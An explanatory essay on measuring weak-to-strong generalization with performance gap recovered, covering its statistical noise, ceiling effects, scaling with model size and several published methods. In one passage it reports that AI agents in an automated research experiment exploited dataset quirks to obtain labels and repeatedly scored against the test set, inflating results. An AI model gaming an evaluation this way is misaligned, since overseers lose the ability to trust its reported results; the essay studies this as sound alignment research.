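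The zero-shot baseline is difficult to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues included one in Anthropic's automated experiment. However, a low zero-shot score may reflect a poor prompt or a model that has not learned to follow instructions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that pretrained models often did no better than chance on their three main tasks, even with a highly optimised prompt, although their algorithm later got high accuracy from the same models. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) likewise reports poor zero-shot results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on maths problems. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that a small model trained to follow instructions may even beat a much larger pretrained model without that training. The value of z should therefore be the best score anyone can get from the strong model without the supervisor's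 labels. If z is too low, adjusted recovery will still give the supervisor credit for the model's prior knowledge.

### How noisy is the ratio?

Dividing by a small gap magnifies measurement error. Let g be the gap, c − w. A small error in the student's score changes PGR by 1/g times that error. An error in the supervisor's score changes it by −(1 − PGR)/g times the error, and an error in the ceiling by −PGR/g times. If the three errors are independent, the standard error (SE) of PGR is approximately

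SE(PGR) ≈ (1/g) × √[SE(s)² + (1 − PGR)² × SE(w)² + PGR² × SE(c)²]

An accuracy a measured on n questions has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). In the basic example, the supervisor scores 0.60, the student 0.75 and the ceiling 0.80, so PGR is 0.75. On 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error between 0.012 and 0.016, and PGR has a standard error of about 0.086.

If the supervisor improves to 0.75 and the student to 0.7875 while the ceiling stays at 0.80, PGR is still 0.75. But the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, and the standard error rises from 0.086 to about 0.33. A 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 1.39, which includes values for both a nearly useless method and a perfect one. Reducing the error to 0.086 would take almost 15,000 questions.

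Adjusted recovery is even noisier than PGR because its gap is never larger. For the student at 0.79, with a baseline of 0.78 and a ceiling of 0.80, the standard error of adjusted recovery on 1,000 questions is about 0.79. When prompting comes this close to the ceiling, reporting s − b in percentage points, with its own confidence interval, is more informative.

Assuming independent errors usually overstates the uncertainty, because researchers normally test all the models on the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises all three scores, and much of that shared error cancels. Resampling whole questions accounts for this. But the formula also leaves out the randomness of training. Two students trained on the same labels in a different order may score differently, and adding test questions does not reduce that variation.

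### What changes the gap?

In practice, the ceiling is the score from one training run, which may fall short of what the strong model can do. If it does, PGR makes the supervision look better than it is. Suppose the ceiling model in the basic example would have reached 0.90 instead of 0.80 with more true labels. With the higher ceiling, the student's PGR would be 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 instead of 0.75.

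This error can also depend on model size. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found that even 1,024 high-quality labels did not reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model knew about MMLU questions, while the same number brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached an accuracy of 0.92 with only ten examples, although its earlier training may have made the task easier. If every ceiling model gets the same limited number of labels, the smallest ones may be the most undertrained. PGR would then be too high for small students, which could hide a real increase in PGR with model size or create a false decrease.

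Changes in method can shift the ceiling too. Burns and colleagues gave some students an extra round of training on the text of conversations, without labels. The extra training also improved models trained on true labels, so the researchers gave it to the ceiling model as well before calculating PGR. Otherwise, they might have mistaken a general improvement in the model for better use of the weak labels.

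Even a fully trained ceiling is not a strict upper limit, because the supervisor may know things that the strong model does not. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The paper attributes this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance, because a second strong model trained on true labels would not repeat all of the ceiling model's mistakes. But a student that combined the supervisor's knowledge with the strong model's could have a PGR above 1.

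On a saturated dataset, where all the models score close to the maximum, the gap between supervisor and ceiling almost disappears. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, left out four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. If the supervisor scores 0.9992, the student 0.9990 and the ceiling 0.9996, PGR is −0.5, although the models are practically equal. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the supervisor beats the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 0.81, the ceiling 0.80 and the student 0.79, PGR is 2, although the student is worse than both. Excluding such datasets is reasonable, but researchers should choose the minimum gap before they see the student's results.

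PGR also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or ROC AUC. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Accuracy also depends on where the model sets the cut-off between "yes" and "no". In the basic example, if the models' scores follow bell curves of equal width and each model uses the best cut-off, accuracies of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80 correspond to AUCs of about 0.64, 0.83 and 0.88, and PGR changes only from 0.75 to 0.78. But a student that ranks the examples as well as the ceiling model does might have an accuracy of only 0.70 if it sets its cut-off badly. Its PGR would then be 0.5 by accuracy and 1 by AUC. Similarly, a model with low zero-shot accuracy may only have a bad cut-off, in which case AUC will show more prior knowledge than accuracy does.

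### What would each explanation predict?

If PGR measures supervision, it should depend little on the student's size when the supervisor and training method stay the same. Larger students might even recover less of the gap, because the labels fall further short of what they can do. If PGR mainly measures prior knowledge, it should rise with student size wherever the zero-shot baseline gets closer to the ceiling as students grow. The table illustrates this with invented scores for a supervisor at 0.60.

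| Student | Zero-shot baseline | Ceiling | PGR if supervision always recovers half the gap | PGR if the student ignores its labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Medium | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Large | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

PGR could rise with model size because larger models have more prior knowledge. But larger models may also be better at working out from flawed labels which task the supervisor had in mind, which would be a success for supervision. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing PGR with PGR₀ on each task. If students rely only on prior knowledge, PGR and PGR₀ should be about equal at every size. If supervision contributes, PGR should stay above PGR₀, and the difference should be largest on tasks like the poems, where the model can't guess what the supervisor wants.

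Another test is to change the supervisor. A student that ignores the supervisor's labels is equally accurate under every supervisor, so its PGR falls as the supervisor improves. With a zero-shot baseline of 0.78 and a ceiling of 0.80, PGR₀ is 0.93 when the supervisor's accuracy is 0.50, 0.90 when it is 0.60 and 0.80 when it is 0.70.

Lang and colleagues' results on SciQ do not fit this pattern. If their student had scored 77.9% under both supervisors, its PGR under the better one would have been −61%, but it was 45%. The labels clearly affected the student, but they may not have helped it. GPT-2's labels may have lowered its score below what it would have reached without them, as happened in chess.

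## How does PGR change as the models grow?

Burns and colleagues, who introduced PGR, found that as the student grew, PGR rose on language tasks, fell on chess puzzles and changed little on a third kind of task. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, which share an architecture and a pretraining dataset but differ in pretraining compute by a factor of up to about ten million. They trained many pairs of supervisors and students, so their results show how PGR changes when either model grows.

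For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. Each dataset had roughly equal numbers of both answers, so guessing scores about 50%. In the chess puzzles, the model had to give the best move in a position. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two assistant responses a person had preferred, which is the judgement RLHF relies on. The table covers plain fine-tuning, where the student trains on the supervisor's labels.

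| Setting | Typical PGR | Larger student, same supervisor | Larger supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls | PGR rises |
| Reward modelling | About 10% | Little change | PGR almost never exceeds 20% |

The paper gives two different figures for its best-known result. According to its introduction, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. A later passage gives a median PGR of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The figures may refer to different supervisors or different averages. In both passages, a modified training method, the confidence loss, raised PGR to nearly 80%.

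PGR fell on chess because the ceiling, the accuracy of models trained on correct moves, rose more with size than the students' accuracy did. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy was nearly flat across sizes. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and every student solves 26%. PGR is 6/20 = 0.30 if the ceiling is 40%, but 6/40 = 0.15 if the ceiling is 60%. PGR can't simply be a measure of general capability, because it fell even though larger students knew more chess, as their higher zero-shot accuracy shows.

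The results for larger supervisors also count against the idea that students ignored their labels. If they had, PGR would have fallen as the supervisor improved, but Burns and colleagues found that it rose on both language tasks and chess. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for accuracy in Pythia, a family of open models, where the same student did better under a larger supervisor. The labels therefore affected the students' performance, though not necessarily for the better.

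### What did the larger students already know?

On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also measured how well models did from a prompt alone. Zero-shot accuracy was poor for most sizes and improved sharply for the largest models. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did nearly as well as fine-tuned models on many tasks. PGR could therefore have risen with student size on language tasks because larger students had more prior knowledge of the tasks, but also because they made better use of the labels. A plot of PGR against size can't separate the two.

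Some of this prior knowledge comes from the human-written text used in pretraining, which very probably included science questions like those in SciQ. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. They warn that it could make their results too optimistic, and suspect that it helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

Leakage could also affect how PGR changes with model size, if larger models retain more of their pretraining data. PGR was lowest in reward modelling, and Burns and colleagues leave open why it was so much lower there than in the language tasks. Leakage would fit this difference, because the pretraining text probably contained little about which of two assistant responses a particular rater would prefer. But the chess models were pretrained on games by players rated 1800 or above, and their PGR still fell with size.

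They ran one experiment without this kind of leakage. AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised two newer vision models pretrained on unlabeled images. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The weaker student scored 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, so its PGR was 4.1/7.1, or 58%. The stronger student scored 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 42%. Both students beat their supervisor without seeing the task in pretraining, but the stronger one recovered a smaller share of its gap.

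This is the only place where Burns and colleagues tabulate PGR for different students of the same supervisor, so we can calculate a rank correlation. The students rank 1 and 2 in capability and 2 and 1 in PGR. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(2 × 3) = −1. But with two students the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless they tie, so this only illustrates the calculation.

### The confidence loss and the student's own answers

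The confidence loss made PGR on language tasks depend more on student size. It mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, but the student's own answer is yes, which counts as 1. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so training pushes the student towards its own answer. Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. After that, the largest students' own answers had three times the weight of the supervisor's labels.

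For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. This is expected because the method draws on the student's prior knowledge, and a student that knows little gains nothing from having its answers reinforced. However, the largest students were also trained with a higher α, so their advantage may not be due to size alone.

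Even with plain fine-tuning, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Overall agreement with the supervisor fell as student size increased in all three settings, although PGR rose clearly in only one of them. On a chess puzzle, a student can disagree with a wrong label and still choose another wrong move, so lower agreement does not guarantee more correct answers.

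Another result suggests that the weak labels did improve the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models first trained on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%, so training on weak labels closed 6 points of the 10-point gap. Part of this gain might come from exposure to the questions rather than from the labels. A control with random labels could test this.

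### A replication with smaller open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. PGR was positive on 21 of 25 datasets, and the team excluded the other four, which were saturated. The effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models. But the replication used only one pair of models, so it can't show how PGR changes with size.

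None of the team's attempts to improve on plain training worked reliably. In one, the student relabelled its own training data, and the team trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels. In others, the team removed examples where a probe's predictions differed strongly from the supervisor's labels, or trained the student only on examples where its confidence was low.

The confidence loss came closest to helping. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the team's two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. A sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size, gives a p-value of about 0.013. The loss may therefore help on most datasets but hurt enough on a few to leave the average benefit uncertain.

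EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Model size is another possible explanation for the team's negative results. The team roughly estimates that its two models fall in the size range where Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit from the confidence loss, and it warns that the results may not hold for larger models.

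### One model at hundreds of stages of pretraining

Models of different sizes differ in more than what they have learned. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the student's size fixed and varied how much pretraining it had received. The students were 154 checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 317 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The supervisors were models from the same families with about a billion parameters. The tasks were to predict which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless.

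The plots show each student's test accuracy, averaged over five training runs, with a horizontal line for the supervisor's accuracy. The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not beat their supervisor. Later checkpoints did, and accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives a strong model the ability to outperform its supervisor.

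This result is about beating the supervisor, so it does not settle how PGR changes. PGR also depends on the ceiling, which changes as pretraining continues, so a student's lead over its supervisor can grow while PGR stays the same. Yao and colleagues also trained ceiling models, so their runs could be used to calculate PGR at every checkpoint.

They did measure how closely student accuracy followed two other quantities, the accuracy of a linear probe on the same task and evaluation loss. Evaluation loss is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The table gives Spearman rank correlations with student accuracy.

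| Model and task | Linear probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.39 | −0.47 |

The loss column is the closest these studies come to a capability correlation for weak-to-strong training. With the signs reversed so that higher means more capable, the correlations are 0.47 to 0.62, above the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues treat as low. But these are correlations with raw accuracy, which we would expect capability to raise. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so the data contain much less independent information than the number of checkpoints suggests.

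Yao and colleagues argue that probe accuracy is a substantially better predictor than loss. The evidence is mixed, because loss has the stronger rank correlation for OLMo on harmlessness. Some link with probe accuracy is also almost inevitable, because the probe and the student classify similar examples using the same model's features. The main difference is that the probe learns from true labels.

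### Why does pretraining help?

Yao and colleagues also explain the effect in a simplified mathematical model. Each input x is a point in d-dimensional space, and the right answer depends only on how far x lies along one direction, v*. The student is also a direction, w, which training rotates. The correlation between w and v* is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to v*. Their correlation is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. For the difficult functions in the model, this is too small for a student that starts at random to learn from, even with true labels, when the number of training examples is only proportional to d.

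Yao and colleagues represent pretraining as principal component analysis on unlabelled inputs, which finds the direction in which they vary most. If this direction is close enough to v*, the student starts in a region where the pull towards v* is stronger than the misleading pull of the supervisor's errors. After T training steps, its expected squared distance from v* is then at most about

rᵀ × D₀ + (1 − rᵀ) × D∞

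Here r is slightly below 1, so rᵀ shrinks as training continues and the bound moves from D₀ towards D∞. D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the favourable region, and D∞ is a lower value that depends on the training step size and the bias in the weak labels. Good pretraining gets the student into the region, but errors in the supervisor's labels still limit how close the bound comes to zero. The checkpoint curves have a similar shape, with early failure followed by a rise and a plateau.

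In the simulations for this theory, a student could be closer to the true direction, v*, than its supervisor was before it had trained on any labels. The supervisor's correlation with v* was 0.5. The distance between two directions of length 1 with correlation ρ is √(2 − 2ρ), so the supervisor was 1.00 from v*. A student with a starting correlation of 0.7 was √0.6, or about 0.77, from v*.

Even a student with such a good start may need the weak labels, because principal component analysis finds a line but can't determine which way along it v* points. In the theory, the weak labels decide this. In another simulation, a student with a starting correlation of about 0.4 started further from v* than its supervisor but finished closer when the learning rate was suitable, so its lead came from training on the weak labels.

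*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes another way labels and pretraining can both contribute. In one of its models, a task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student learns that part from the supervisor's labels and already has the hard part from pretraining. Either more pretraining or better supervision would improve such a student.

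A student can beat its supervisor without being more capable. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student and supervisor that are both linear regression models with the same features and training rule. The student learns only from the supervisor's predictions, yet it can be more accurate if the number of examples is in the right range. With too few examples it learns too little of the signal, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's errors. The paper also studies a student with more features than its supervisor, which in some conditions improves on the supervisor only if it has enough features.

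The number of labels matters for language models too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that a student with unlimited data should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would make PGR zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that larger students beat smaller teachers only when teacher-generated training data was limited. With enough data, the student's prediction error rose again until it matched the teacher's. A study of PGR and model size therefore has to control the amount of weakly labelled data, or effects of that amount could be mistaken for effects of size.

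### Gains from different knowledge

The supervisor may also contain knowledge that the student lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested this in 180 training runs, pairing each of four supervisors (roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 of the language tasks.

The paper measures how similar two models are by how much more often they agree than we would expect from their accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probabilities each model assigns to its answers.

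Student models gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The squared correlations are 0.72 and 0.12, so most of the original relationship overlapped with the accuracy gap. The remaining association fits the idea that students learn information from the supervisor that they lacked.

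These gains are each student's improvement over its own starting accuracy after training only a classifier head, not PGRs. But the paper's average accuracies allow a rough calculation of PGR. Students started at 75.1%, supervisors scored 79.2%, students reached 82.5% after training on weak labels, and the ceiling was 86.3%. PGR is therefore (82.5 − 79.2)/(86.3 − 79.2) = 0.46. A student that stayed at its starting accuracy would have a PGR of (75.1 − 79.2)/(86.3 − 79.2) = −0.58, so knowledge already available at the start can't account for the positive PGR.

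That is good evidence that weak supervision can help, but the choice of models favoured that result. The researchers also tried weaker supervisors, including a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some were less accurate than the student was before training, and training on their labels made the student worse. The researchers excluded these from the analysis. Scalable oversight is meant for supervisors who know less than the model, so the excluded cases are especially relevant.

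The trained student also correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The paper attributes these answers to elicitation of the student's own knowledge. Gains from knowledge that the supervisor has and the student lacks may become rarer as models improve. Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, and supervisors and students may follow the same trend.

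### Has anyone correlated PGR with capability?

No published study appears to have run the capability-correlation test on PGR. Several recent experiments vary model size, but they measure other things or change more than one variable at a time.

*EnsemW2S* (2025) comes close to measuring how PGR changes with student size. To test a method that combines several weak supervisors, it trains pairs of Pythia models of many sizes and plots both accuracy and PGR. The method gave consistent improvements except where the models were too small to learn much. To calculate the correlation between PGR and student size, we would need the numbers behind the plots, with the supervisor and method held fixed.

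*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements in alignment when the supervisor and student are closer in size, and when the student is larger. The evidence for the second claim includes a comparison between a 3-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion one and a 1.5-billion model supervising a 3-billion one. Both models are larger in the first pair, so the comparison can't show whether the student's size made the difference.

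*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested teachers and students of several sizes, with the student learning from the teacher during pretraining. Smaller teachers improved larger students' accuracy on later tasks and their predictions of unfamiliar kinds of text. But every smaller teacher made the 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like the training data. The benefit of a weak teacher thus depended on both the test and the student's size.

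Combining PGRs from different papers would not reliably show the effect of model size, because training methods can matter more than size. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one on grade-school maths. Changing the training method raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5% and PGR from 7% to 120%. A 6.3-point gain in accuracy therefore raised PGR by 113 points, which implies that the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling was only about 5.6 points. A difference in PGR between papers could easily come from the method or a small gap rather than the size of the student.

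A direct test would train students of many sizes with the same supervisor, method and number of labels, and would record each student's zero-shot baseline. Five students would be too few, because even a rank correlation of 0.9 would have a two-sided p-value of 0.083, and only a perfect ordering would give one below 0.05. The test should also calculate the correlation separately for each task. If PGR rose with every increase in size on language tasks and fell with every increase on chess, the two correlations would be 1 and −1, and averaging them would give 0, as if capability made no difference.

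## Can PGR be raised while the models stay the same?

PGR can rise a lot without any change to the models. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, it went from 0.23 to 0.97 on one task with the same two models throughout. Fixing the pair is the cleanest control for capability. It holds the supervisor's score, the ceiling and the strong model's zero-shot baseline constant, so PGR can rise only if the student gives more right answers, and a better base model can't be the reason.

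The strong model's own knowledge may still explain the rise in PGR. We have to look at what each method does with the weak labels to find out how much the supervisor contributed.

### Nine agents and one pair of models

Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters, as the student. They chose this pair because the performance gap was large, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses was better. The training data came from two collections of rated responses, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined held-out examples from these collections with examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which were not used in training.

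Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. The first trained the student on all the weak labels, and the second trained it only on the confident ones. The third was an unsupervised method based on the strong model's zero-shot answers, and the fourth trained the strong model to write critiques that would help the supervisor. The best PGR was 0.23.

Their fifth baseline was the strong model, given a highly optimised prompt but no training. They plot this zero-shot PGR but don't state it in the text, though they say most baselines scored around 0.2. If it was no higher than 0.23, a PGR of 0.97 corresponds to an adjusted recovery of at least (0.97 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23) = 0.96. Simple prompting therefore explains very little of the later result, although better ways of drawing out the strong model's knowledge might explain more.

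The nine Claude agents worked in separate sandboxes and shared findings and code. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. They reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Anthropic reports that in a run without different suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and PGR reached almost three times the human baseline.

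The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents never received the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. Some agents also trained with many random seeds and kept the best result, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

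The single score also combines results on familiar and unfamiliar data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studies reward models, reports these results separately and estimates how much of the shortfall on unfamiliar preferences is due to weak labels.

### Where the right answers came from

One of the agents' methods had a PGR of 0.93. It begins with contrastive consistency search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. Swapping two responses should flip the correct choice, so the search favours a direction whose output also flips. The table shows the remaining steps.

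| Step | Source of the information |
|---|---|
| Fit a probe to each layer of the strong model and keep the most consistent one | Strong model |
| Decide which end of the probe's scale means "better" by checking which agrees with more weak labels | Weak labels, but only for one either-or choice |
| Give examples a high weight if the probe and the weak label agree, and a very low one if they disagree | Both |
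| Train the student briefly on the reweighted examples, using the weak labels | Both |
| Try random changes to the student's parameters and move towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the responses swap places | Strong model |
| Average 16 trained copies, each tested with the responses in both orders | Strong model |

A weak supervisor is enough to choose which way round the probe should be. Suppose the probe is right on 75% of pairs, the supervisor is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 55% of pairs, or on 45% if the probe is the wrong way round. With 1,000 labels, a majority picks the right way round about 99.9% of the time, so a much better supervisor could hardly improve the choice.

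The reweighting makes more use of the labels. In the same example, the probe and the supervisor are right 0.45/0.55 = 82% of the time when they agree, compared with 75% for the probe alone. The supervisor's labels therefore help filter out the probe's mistakes, even though the probe would have given the remaining examples the same labels.

The random search in the fifth step uses no labels. Its score is the student's consistency multiplied by its confidence. If the student gives the response shown first a 90% chance of being better, and a 10% chance after the order is swapped, its consistency is 1 and its confidence is |2 × 0.9 − 1| = 0.8, so it scores 0.8. A student that gives the response shown first 90% in both orders scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But a student that prefers the worse response with the same consistency and confidence also scores 0.8, so this step depends on the earlier ones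 to make the student prefer the better response.

There is some evidence that the probe alone can't explain the 0.93. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on Llama 3 models. On a task where models chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the best probe was right only 53% of the time, even though the researchers used true labels to decide which of its two outputs meant "better". If the probe was equally poor in Qwen3-4B, the weak labels or the later training must have contributed most of the improvement. A useful test would be to run the whole method with the weak labels used only to decide which output means "better". Wen, Qiu and colleagues report no score for this version, though they say the agents usually removed components that made no difference.

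The last step, averaging 16 copies and testing both orders, would improve almost any classifier, including one trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues gave their ceiling model the same extra training as the student for this reason. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe their ceiling only as the student trained on true labels. If it was a single model tested in one order, part of the 0.93 reflects a general improvement unrelated to supervision.

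Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, replaces the weak labels with estimates that combine both models' predictions using Bayes' rule. It runs the untrained strong model on each pair with several prompts and in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of examples, based partly on the supervisor's confidence and whether the two models' predictions match.

Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor's estimated reliability is 60%, the odds on A are (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) = 2.67, or a probability of 73%, so the new label favours A despite the supervisor's choice. With a reliability of 90%, the probability of A would be 31%, and the label would favour B. With a reliability of 50%, it would stay at 80%, the strong model's original estimate. The student trains on these estimates, and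 its predictions are then used in another round of estimates.

Some of the agents' methods depended more on the supervisor. One with a PGR of 0.68 trained the student for two epochs (passes through the data) on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then for three gentler epochs on all of them. The supervisor provided every label, and the strong model was not used to select examples. This suggests that better use of weak labels can raise PGR far above 0.23, though the agents' repeated scoring may have inflated this result too. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, also trained on weak labels but relied partly on the strong model, using its representations to choose which half of the labels to keep.

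These methods all count as weak-to-strong supervision, but they involve different amounts of oversight. An overseer should be able to correct a model that misunderstands the task. The 0.93 method gives very little weight to examples where the supervisor and the probe disagree, so it works well when the supervisor is mistaken but badly when the model is.

In Wen, Ankner and colleagues' poem task, where the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun, a probe would probably pick up a different standard of quality. The method would then discount the pairs where the sun poem was worse by the probe's standard, even though only those pairs could show the student which standard the supervisor meant. In the remaining pairs, the sun poem would win by either standard. A PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences does not measure whether the method can teach a standard the model would not already assume,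 because a pretrained model probably already has a good idea of what makes a chat response helpful.

### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then applied two methods that the agents had found on chat data to two new tasks, checking solutions to maths problems and checking code. They allowed the methods' settings to change but not their components. Both tests included some unfamiliar data. The maths test had competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, and the coding test had problems harder than those in the training set.

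Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. Since the agents developed neither method on these tasks, these results are better evidence than the PGR of 0.97 that the improvement was more than luck.

They also suggest that the strong model's prior knowledge mattered. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the method that failed on coding relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths. Keeping the models the same therefore didn't entirely remove the influence of capability, because the same model can know much more about one task than another. A method that relied on the supervisor would be less sensitive to this difference.

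The team also tried the 0.78 method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and data on which chat responses were more helpful. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it was the one that combines both models' outputs. The method with a PGR of 0.93 therefore hasn't been tested at that scale.

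Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to how little the strong model contributed. When they had the base model choose between two responses, its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-token answer, with no reasoning beforehand.

Results from Wen, Ankner and colleagues support this explanation. They used their unsupervised method to train a reward model from the Claude Sonnet 4 base model, then used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Sonnet 4 therefore had useful knowledge about which responses were better, and the April trial probably failed to elicit it.

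### Answers from neither model

On the maths and coding tasks, some of the agents' shortcuts exploited patterns in the datasets that revealed many labels, without using the supervisor or the strong model's knowledge. For example, the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and working out which language model had written a coding solution helped to label it. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. It had tried to remove such patterns beforehand, but nobody on the team predicted the ones the agents found.

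Testing on unfamiliar data did not expose the shortcuts, because that data contained the same patterns. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) checks that a method leaves general capability intact, but this kind of check would probably miss the shortcuts too, since a model can exploit a quirk of one dataset without getting worse at anything else. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing new methods on entirely new datasets.

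### Selective supervision and its ablations

Lang and colleagues also raised PGR with a fixed pair of models. Their selective method uses its classifier to replace some weak labels with the strong model's own answers, and averages each remaining label with the labels of similar questions. The table shows how much each part contributed when a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 14-billion-parameter one.

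| Training method | PGR on SciQ | PGR on BoolQ | PGR on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Smoothed weak labels, no classifier | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| Weak labels, with the classifier trained but not used | 64% | 33% | 30% |
| Classifier used to replace labels, no smoothing | 67% | 38% | 38% |
| Full method | 71% | 41% | 45% |

Lang and colleagues conclude that identifying what the strong model knows matters most, because removing the classifier lowers PGR more than removing the smoothing does. But the third row is evidence of another cause. In that version, the student still trained on the original weak labels, while a second output learned to predict which questions the model could answer. The second output's training used true answers from ARC, another set of science questions. Adding this training raised PGR by 20, 16 and 9 points on the three datasets,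 and using the classifier to replace labels added only another 3, 5 and 8. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra training based on true answers, which is neither weak supervision nor the strong model's prior knowledge.

The changes in accuracy were also small. On SciQ, the full method's 26-point gain in PGR came from an accuracy gain of only 2.5 points. Lang and colleagues' main comparisons don't include the strong model answering alone, so it is hard to tell how much the student already knew.

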